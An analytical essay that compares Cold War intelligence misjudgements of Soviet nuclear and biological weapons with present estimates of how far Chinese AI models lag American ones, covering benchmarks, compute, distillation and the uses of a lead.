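The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its forecast that the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date mid-1950. CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. They were too cut off from scientific intelligence to know better, according to William Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive.

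The forecast had become less accurate as the analysts studied the question. In October 1946, with hardly any evidence, they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they grew more confident and moved towards the later date, as the CIA historian Donald Steury shows in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), by Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, reports that most American atomic scientists had predicted more accurately. At the end of the war, they thought the Soviets would need four or five years. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

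The analysts misjudged how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. They could not see inside Soviet laboratories, but they thought they could measure the supply of ore. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade uranium in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up the ore elsewhere and restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. The analysts therefore expected the Soviet programme to be short of material for years.

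Evidence against this arrived in December 1946. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory had begun distilling very pure calcium and sending it east. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Chemists can use calcium this pure to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The quantity implied that the Soviets might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Shipping papers later showed wagonloads going to a known uranium plant near Moscow.

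In June 1947 the analysts concluded that this much calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive in one type of atomic bomb. But known Soviet uranium reserves could not supply two such reactors. The analysts trusted the reserve estimates and decided that the programme was going badly. In the same report they calculated that if the Soviets now matched the wartime American pace, a bomb could come no earlier than January 1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, about four months before even this worst-case date.

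The Soviets were indeed short of uranium. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 they did not know where they would find enough. But Stalin had just made the bomb his highest priority, and prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany the following year. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe. The American analysts had correctly identified the uranium shortage as the main obstacle, but they treated it as fixed when Stalin was prepared to spend almost anything to end it.

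Espionage also helped. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and they built their first bomb to that design. This is an early example of drafting, in which a follower (a developer or country that is behind) saves time and money by using what the leader has already found. Burr puts the saving at a year or two. By that estimate, the Soviets would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without the spies, still well before the CIA's most probable date. Holloway points out that Soviet physicists had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of explosive material, and that they were good enough to use what Fuchs sent. The Soviet project was also behind its own schedule, as its scientific head had first promised a bomb for 1947.

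An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the test on 3 September, and President Harry Truman announced the news on the 23rd. Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up their own work. American intelligence went from underestimating Soviet nuclear power to overestimating it in about a month. Within two weeks of Truman's announcement, US Air Force intelligence was estimating that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951.

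Burr writes that the end of the American nuclear monopoly emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South. But a correct forecast would not have stopped the Soviet bomb. It would have given Washington two or three years to work out a response, and Truman took four months to make the largest decision that followed from the test.

### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which people in 1949 called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. The fusion fuel is cheap, and a designer can make the explosion bigger by adding more. After the Soviet test, several physicists and politicians wanted the United States to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible.

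The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and all eight members present opposed it. They gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But they objected that a weapon with no upper limit on its power could hardly be used except to kill vast numbers of civilians, and six of them warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide".

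They also argued that the United States could safely do without the Super. Building one would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, they wrote, and if the Soviets ever used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They proposed making more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield. The six wanted to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could develop the weapon without testing it and other countries would probably detect the test.

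The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman their joint memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), in which three of them advised against building it for the time being. One of the three, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop one about as quickly as the Americans.

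In a memorandum of 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They added that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, gave the fullest case for going ahead. He thought the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that reversing it during a crisis might look like a preparation for war. He also argued that the Soviets had probably known the principle for years, so any programme of theirs "may be well along to completion".

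Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He did not try the secret approach to Moscow first.

Strauss's claim about the gap was partly right. Soviet physicists had been studying the weapon for several years, with help from Fuchs's reports, and by mid-1949 they had recommended a proper research programme. But their leaders had not acted on this. German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the leaders put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. A Soviet committee took up the subject within four days of the announcement, and on 26 February the government ordered two designs. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, told Stalin that the enemy was going to have a powerful new weapon and the Soviet Union needed it too.

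Truman's decision therefore set off the Soviet programme that Strauss feared was nearly complete. The programme might have started anyway. Holloway says Beria had not acted on the physicists' recommendation because he was preoccupied with testing the atomic bomb, and he would probably have returned to it. But the documents do not support the view that the Soviet Union was already racing.

The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb design on 1 November 1952, with an explosion equal to about 10 million tons of TNT. On 12 August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The two devices were very different, though people often cite the gap of less than ten months between the tests to show how close the race was. The Soviet bomb produced about 400,000 tons, less than a pure atomic bomb the Americans had tested the previous November, and its design could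 not be enlarged without limit. The Soviets first tested a design comparable to the American one on 22 November 1955, three years after the Americans. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the same correction. Goncharov, who was on the Soviet side, still thinks the Soviets had caught up by 1955, since they dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft before the Americans did.

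### Whether the United States could have waited

York estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their 1953 bomb anyway. In his worst plausible case, they would also have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did. The Americans would have detected the 1953 test and started a crash programme. They would have had better computers than in 1950 and results from smaller fusion experiments, and York expected them to succeed between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, because building an arsenal after one successful test takes much longer, and the United States could produce weapons faster.

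York thought it more probable that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without an American explosion to show them that a much better design existed. He believed the 1952 test had shown them this. Documents released since then suggest otherwise. According to Holloway, the Soviet leaders did not know how powerful that explosion was and were not even sure that it had involved fusion. But Goncharov describes how news of an American test on 1 March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that the Americans had found a better method, which they worked out for themselves in March and April. An American success did push the Soviets forward, as York believed, but it was a later test than the one he identified.

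The best-known witness on the other side is Andrei Sakharov, who worked on both the 1953 and 1955 bombs and later became the Soviet Union's most famous dissident. He thought Soviet leaders would have taken any American renunciation as a trick or stupidity, according to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, and he dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had no access to Stalin's thinking. Still, his view fits Holloway's finding that Stalin told his colleagues the Americans would keep trying to intimidate the Soviets if they looked weak.

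York and Sakharov disagree less than it seems. York had already assumed that Stalin would not hold back. He gave much less than an even chance to the best outcome, a delay that lasted until more reasonable leaders in both countries could negotiate. If Sakharov was right, that chance was even smaller, but York's main argument still holds. The United States could have waited safely even if the Soviets did not, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and a good chance of detecting a rival's test.

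York's argument is weakest on politics. He judged the danger by the number and power of each side's weapons, and by that measure a Soviet lead of a few months would have been harmless. But Khrushchev, who later bluffed about his missiles, would surely have tried to exploit a hydrogen bomb that the Americans could not yet match.

### Biological weapons

The United States did stop work on one kind of weapon without waiting for the Soviets. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. The government already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to fear that if it perfected biological weapons, poorer countries would copy them as a cheap means of mass killing.

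Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

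American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet suspicion that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has written that the United States used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work on germ weapons. If so, the United States was promoting a false claim of a gap in its own favor. But suspicion can't fully explain the Soviet program. The Soviets had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and a treaty without inspections made it easy to continue.

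In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a breach of the treaty but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The West learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

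Stopping does not seem to have made the United States much less safe. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. Vaccines might have, and Nixon had kept defensive research going. Nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and the only people known to have died because of the expanded programme were Soviet citizens. But for more than a decade the United States did not know how large the danger was, and it might have spent more on vaccines if it had. Soviet leaders behaved much as Sakharov thought Stalin would have over the hydrogen bomb, but the consequences for the United States were closer to what York would have expected, because the country had another way to deter an attack.

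### Telling real rivals from imagined ones

| Case | Claim | Evidence then | Truth | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Old uranium surveys; calcium shipments that pointed the other way | Tested August 1949 | Controls on ore and equipment; rapid build-up after the test | American monopoly ended; pressure for a hydrogen bomb |
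| Hydrogen bomb | Soviets might be close to finishing | Soviet atomic test; widely known physics | Soviet studies, but no decision to build | Americans went ahead in January 1950 | Comparable tests in 1952 and 1955 |
| Biological weapons | Soviets suspected a hidden American programme | Treaty without inspections; perhaps false American reports | Americans had stopped; Soviets expanded | Americans kept only defensive research | No known Soviet attack; deadly leak in 1979 |

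Together with the German bomb, the bomber gap and the missile gap, this makes six cases. The Americans exaggerated the threat in three of them and underestimated it in two, while the hydrogen bomb falls somewhere between. Six cases are too few to show how often warnings about rivals are wrong. Even if someone had picked six warnings at random and found three of them false, the true share of false warnings could easily be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

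These six cases are not a random sample. Historians write about intelligence estimates that went badly wrong, and few people remember the ones that were roughly right. No complete list of official warnings about rivals exists, so we can't tell what fraction the famous mistakes represent. The cases also influenced one another. The Soviet atomic test led to the hydrogen bomb decision, and the bomber forecast shaped the missile forecast. All six involve the United States and one of two dictatorships, which makes them a poor guide to competition between companies.

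The cases are more useful for showing what kind of evidence to trust. In the missile gap, analysts theorized that the Soviets had a huge missile force, but the tests and building sites it would have required were missing. In the case of the Soviet atomic bomb, analysts theorized that Moscow lacked uranium, while trains were carrying calcium to a uranium plant for which uranium production was the only plausible use. Physical evidence was more reliable than theory both times. But the important clue is easier to pick out afterwards. In 1947 the report of the calcium was one among many, and it contradicted what looked like solid science.

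Secrecy was a much less reliable sign. Belfield suggests watching whether a rival's top researchers stop publishing. Steury notes that Soviet physicists stopped openly discussing work related to atomic energy when the Second World War began. But Stalin did not order a crash programme until August 1945, so someone who relied on their silence would have raised the alarm years too early. Strauss had a similar problem in 1949. He knew that the Soviets understood the principle of the hydrogen bomb and had the skill to build one, but he could not tell from this whether anyone had given the order to do so.

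Physical evidence also reveals some technologies more readily than others. An atomic programme needs mines and reactors, and its tests leave radioactive dust that a plane can collect thousands of kilometres away. A biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and its workers can test what they make without producing a signal that other countries can detect. The Soviets hid a biological weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people this way until one of them defected.

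## Measuring the gap in AI

When Americans first argued about whether a rival was ahead in AI, nobody had an agreed way to measure the technology. In earlier arms races, intelligence agencies could count bombers and track shipments of calcium.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981, Japanese officials and engineers invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and described a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech, and translate between languages. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for the project, and a new institute in Tokyo began work in 1982.

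Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan meant to dominate the computer industry through AI and that the United States needed a national effort of its own. They had some reason to worry, because Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips. But that was a lead in manufacturing, and the evidence on AI itself was largely a Japanese plan. Feigenbaum also had an interest in the matter, because he had helped found companies that sold expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

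Governments took the warning seriously. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to produce a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Its planners had wanted a big computing programme anyway, but fear of Japan helped them sell it to Congress. Britain began the Alvey Programme, which cost about £350 million, the same year, after a British delegation returned worried from the Tokyo conference.

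Japan ended the main project in 1992, having spent about $400 million. Its engineers had built computers that ran logic programs quickly by working on many parts of a problem at once. But the machines could not hold a conversation, hardly anyone wanted to buy them, and ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. The ministry gave the software away. DARPA had already cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, when several of its showpiece projects disappointed.

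The forecast was badly wrong, but it did far less harm than the missile gap. Most of the money went into research that had other uses, and Japan was an ally with no reason to respond by building weapons. The weak point in the reasoning was inferring what Japan's engineers could do from what its government had announced.

### Claims that China is winning

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China would soon match or overtake the United States. He thought AI had moved from discovery to application, which rewards data, hard-driving companies and government support. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in 2021 and told the *Financial Times* that China had effectively won already. By December 2024, experts were saying that the leading Chinese models were about as good as American ones, according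 to The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024).

A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people said that China had caught up, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. After another DeepSeek release in April 2026, *Crossed Wires* (2026), a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, suggested that China might gradually be winning.

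Every model at the frontier has been American since 2023, when the research group Epoch AI's comparison begins. The experts of December 2024 had particularly unlucky timing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, estimates that the best open-weight model that month was almost ten months behind, the widest gap in the series.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has compared talk of an AI gap with the bomber gap and the missile gap. The comparison fits in that people treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, and companies and armed forces both gain from the fear of falling behind. It fits less well on secrecy, because Americans could not test Soviet missiles, but anyone can download a Chinese model and test it.

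Claims about the gap have continued, even though these measurements ought to settle most arguments. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could relax. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks people look beyond the test results to resources that seem likely to bring China victory later.

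China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Talent is a better argument that China has an advantage, since Chinese-born researchers make up a large share of the world's best, but many of them work in America. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data looks even weaker. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and China's large platforms block outsiders and one another from much of what their users write.

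### From test scores to months

Researchers usually measure the gap with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They take a follower's score, find the leader's earliest model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's release. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

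Neither model changed in those 29 days. A lag calculated this way drops when a follower releases a good model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Journalists mostly write about the gap when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest.

The method also explains how a follower can keep matching the leader's earlier models and still remain behind. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would match that month's frontier by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tang was right on the index that Raschka uses, where Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, the leading public model of June, within five months. But by December the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points to Kimi's 337.

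Differences in points or percentages are much harder to interpret than differences in time. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) attributes the 2.7% figure used by the *Washington Examiner* to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In June, the Hindustan Times article put Fable 5 about 17% ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. By late November, the main Artificial Analysis index had Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which makes the American score 38% higher. The difference between 2.7% and 38% does not mean that the American lead grew fourteenfold in a few months, because a percentage depends on the scale, and a test that every good model nearly passes will make any two of them look alike.

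Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests that autumn, partly by adding one that measures how often a model makes up an answer when it does not have the correct one. Chinese models did worse on this test. Raschka avoided the problem of changing tests by using another of the firm's indexes, which keeps a common scale over time.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It measures the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale.

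Raschka's three-month figure measures one model on one day. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service, whereas Epoch's seven-month figure compares countries. People often confuse the two comparisons because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. But Amazon's Ergo, which is American and open-weight, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Someone who judged the United States by its open-weight models would conclude that it was three months behind China.

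When Epoch compares open with closed models, its figure is much nearer to Raschka's. From January to May 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. The scores also have margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, but the true value could plausibly be about three points higher or lower. If eight points correspond to four months, three points correspond to a month and a half, so a difference of a few weeks could be due to measurement error.

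Estimates also differ depending on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment told the Hindustan Times that Chinese companies appear to tailor their models to the tests, possibly without meaning to. A US government study in May 2026 found a gap of similar size. These findings are a good reason to treat the shortest estimates as a lower limit, at least for work that does not resemble an exam.

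Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a measure closer to real work in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Using data on how long tasks take a skilled person, it estimated the longest task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. By this measure, open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

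If both rates held, open models would catch up with closed models in about eleven months, because the 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling and open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month. This is the best numerical case that China is about to catch up, but it depends on extending two fitted lines a long way. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. Its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

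Hacking ability matters more for national security than a general average does. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous GLM and a DeepSeek model on separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Decoder reports AISI's concern that, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, this lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare after a new ability appears at the frontier.

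| Source | Comparison | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average | Since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, same index | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private | Before June 2026 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months | Mid-2026 |
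| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Barry | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model and best public closed models | 3 months | 3 December 2026 |

As of late 2026, the United States is three to nine months ahead of China in AI, probably around six, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise general estimate. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. His number was sound, but whether every month counts is a separate claim that no benchmark can support.

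### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these estimates are based on public release dates. American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore adds two months to the American lead. That would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine and Raschka's from three to five.

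Two months is the writer's personal estimate, but one recent case supports it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale in June.

China has unreleased models as well. Carlos Perez, an intelligence specialist at the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one because outsiders can't see these models. They are the closest parallel in AI to the missile gap's hidden launch sites. A sceptic can reply that a secret model far ahead of China's public ones would require, most obviously, a very large number of advanced chips.

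### Compute as a measure

The gap can be measured by the chips that go into AI or by how the resulting models perform on benchmarks. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what Chinese companies rent abroad.

China cannot easily make up the difference with its own chips. American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of mass production, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI explains. Late in 2026 the United States also tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that had been renting American chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models as a result.

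Compute is a poor guide to the present gap, for the same reason that floor space was a poor guide to the number of Soviet bombers, but it is more useful as a check on other estimates. A country with a sixteenth of its rival's compute should be much more than six months behind. Chinese engineers are inventive, particularly in getting more out of limited hardware, but American companies can read about the same techniques and have far more chips for testing their own, so something else must also be helping China keep up.

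### Drafting and distillation

Much of that help comes from what ChinaTalk calls drafting, a cycling term for riding close behind someone to face less wind. Chinese companies can skip methods that have already failed elsewhere and buy specialised training data a few months later, when it costs far less. They also read American research, pick up gossip and sometimes steal secrets.

The best-documented channel is distillation, which Toner (2026) described in testimony to a US Senate committee as prompting one model to produce training data for another. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can collect the worked answers this process produces and train on them directly.

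DeepSeek has shown, on a small scale, how well a model can learn from a stronger model's output. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a well-known mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

American companies say that Chinese ones are doing the same to them. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to carry out over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly on multi-step programming tasks that a model carries out by itself. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. Anthropic uses these figures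 to argue for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt its competitors. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

Distillation is less sinister than words like "theft" suggest. It doesn't reveal a model's weights or code, and American companies also learn from one another's models, as Daily Maverick points out. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and business, argued that only some Chinese companies did it, mainly start-ups short of data, and that Anthropic had not caught any of the technology giants. Anthropic has since attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, one of those giants, which weakens that defence.

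Copying the leader's methods helps a follower only so much. Even if a Chinese company understood a new American method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and American companies would keep advancing in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude would at best let them keep narrowing the gap but make it hard to pull ahead.

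### A worked example

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months.

A simple model shows how compute turns into months. Suppose that what a developer can build depends on its effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and that leader and follower both double theirs every *T* months. If the leader has *R* times as much, the follower needs log₂ *R* doublings to reach the leader's present position, so

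lead in months = *T* × log₂ *R*.

A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies one doubling every 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. ChinaTalk does not give this rate, but the rate follows from its other two numbers if the model is right. On the same assumptions, the 6.5 months that distillation recovers equal two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their present compute would.

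The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Months per doubling | Lead from 16 times the compute | Lead left if distillation recovers half | Lead left if it recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 3.25 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 8 months | 9.5 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 12 months | 17.5 months |

The 13-month estimate depends much less on the compute ratio. If the true ratio were 8 instead of 16, the estimate would fall only to 9.75 months, and a ratio of 32 would raise it to 16.25 months.

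The table also shows why a shrinking lead in months need not mean that China is gaining. If AI progress speeds up so that effective compute doubles every two months, the same 16-fold advantage amounts to an 8-month lead, down from 13 months. The follower is still four doublings behind, but each doubling takes less time.

The result of 6.5 months is close to Epoch's average of seven, but this does not confirm it, because a lead of 16 months with 9.5 recovered would give the same answer. The estimate of how much distillation recovers relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its own models. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. If the real gap is nine months once unreleased models are included, then without distillation China would be 15.5 months behind, which implies a doubling every 3.9 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology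 & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though experts working from the same few facts will tend to agree.

A better test of how much distillation matters began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90–99%, although it expects them to find ways around the barriers. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. Tom's Hardware already reports a forecast that the gap will reach up to nine months. However, the United States restricted access to rented chips at about the same time, so a wider gap could be due to either measure. If the gap stays at six months despite both, the Institute for Progress has probably overestimated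 how much China depends on American work.

### Whether China is running the same race

A gap measures only how far apart two developers are, not whether the one behind is pursuing the same goal.

The strongest evidence that China is trying to lead in AI comes from Chinese plans. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies concluded in their March 2026 threat assessment that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. Some Chinese founders also want to build AGI, as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, decided after the launch of ChatGPT that AGI was a good bet, and he said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

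The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found Chinese papers on how to distil the reasoning of leading models and avoid detection. Researchers connected with China's army, its defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced much of the work on avoiding detection.

But a country can plan to lead in AI without planning to build superintelligence. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It calls for AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi see Chinese companies competing on "cost, openness and distribution" while the United States keeps its lead in capability.

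Haydn Belfield's tests for a sprint support the same conclusion. Chinese companies publish their methods and give away their best models, and even the military-linked papers on distillation were public. Alibaba plans to spend far less over three years than four American companies are spending in one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Beijing's behaviour over chips is the most telling evidence. The US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but none of the chips had arrived by the time of The Cipher Brief's report because Chinese officials were steering companies towards domestic suppliers. A government that believed it was months from a decisive technology would surely have taken the chips. Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest in which it no longer needs American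 hardware, but that differs from the race Scott Bessent described, in which losing is final.

Chinese commentators tend to describe the race as an American idea. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told Qi that Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, did not believe in Amodei's slowdown. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called for cooperation and warned against fear-mongering and vicious competition.

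These remarks appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, and none of the experts builds AI. The remarks are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what it intends. Ma's comment is still revealing because it uses the same reasoning that American officials apply to China.

The available evidence is consistent with Chinese companies chasing the frontier while their government cares more about using AI widely and making its own chips. The government's priorities could change quickly. Soviet leaders ordered work on a hydrogen bomb within a month of Truman's announcement of the American program. But if the Chinese government made a similar decision about superintelligence, it could not buy or make enough chips in a month.

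## Asking what a lead would be used for

Whether an American lead of about six months makes AI safer depends on how its holders use it. Those who argue for leading usually promise to slow down when it matters. Governments and companies have been ahead before, and their conduct then gives some idea of how reliable such promises are.

### The buffer argument

Suppose a developer that is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival stops making its models more capable and works on safety instead, while the rival continues at its old pace. The rival catches up after *L* months, so that is the most extra time the leader can take without losing first place. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the rival takes 2*L* months to catch up, but the leader still gains only *L* months of extra time in total.

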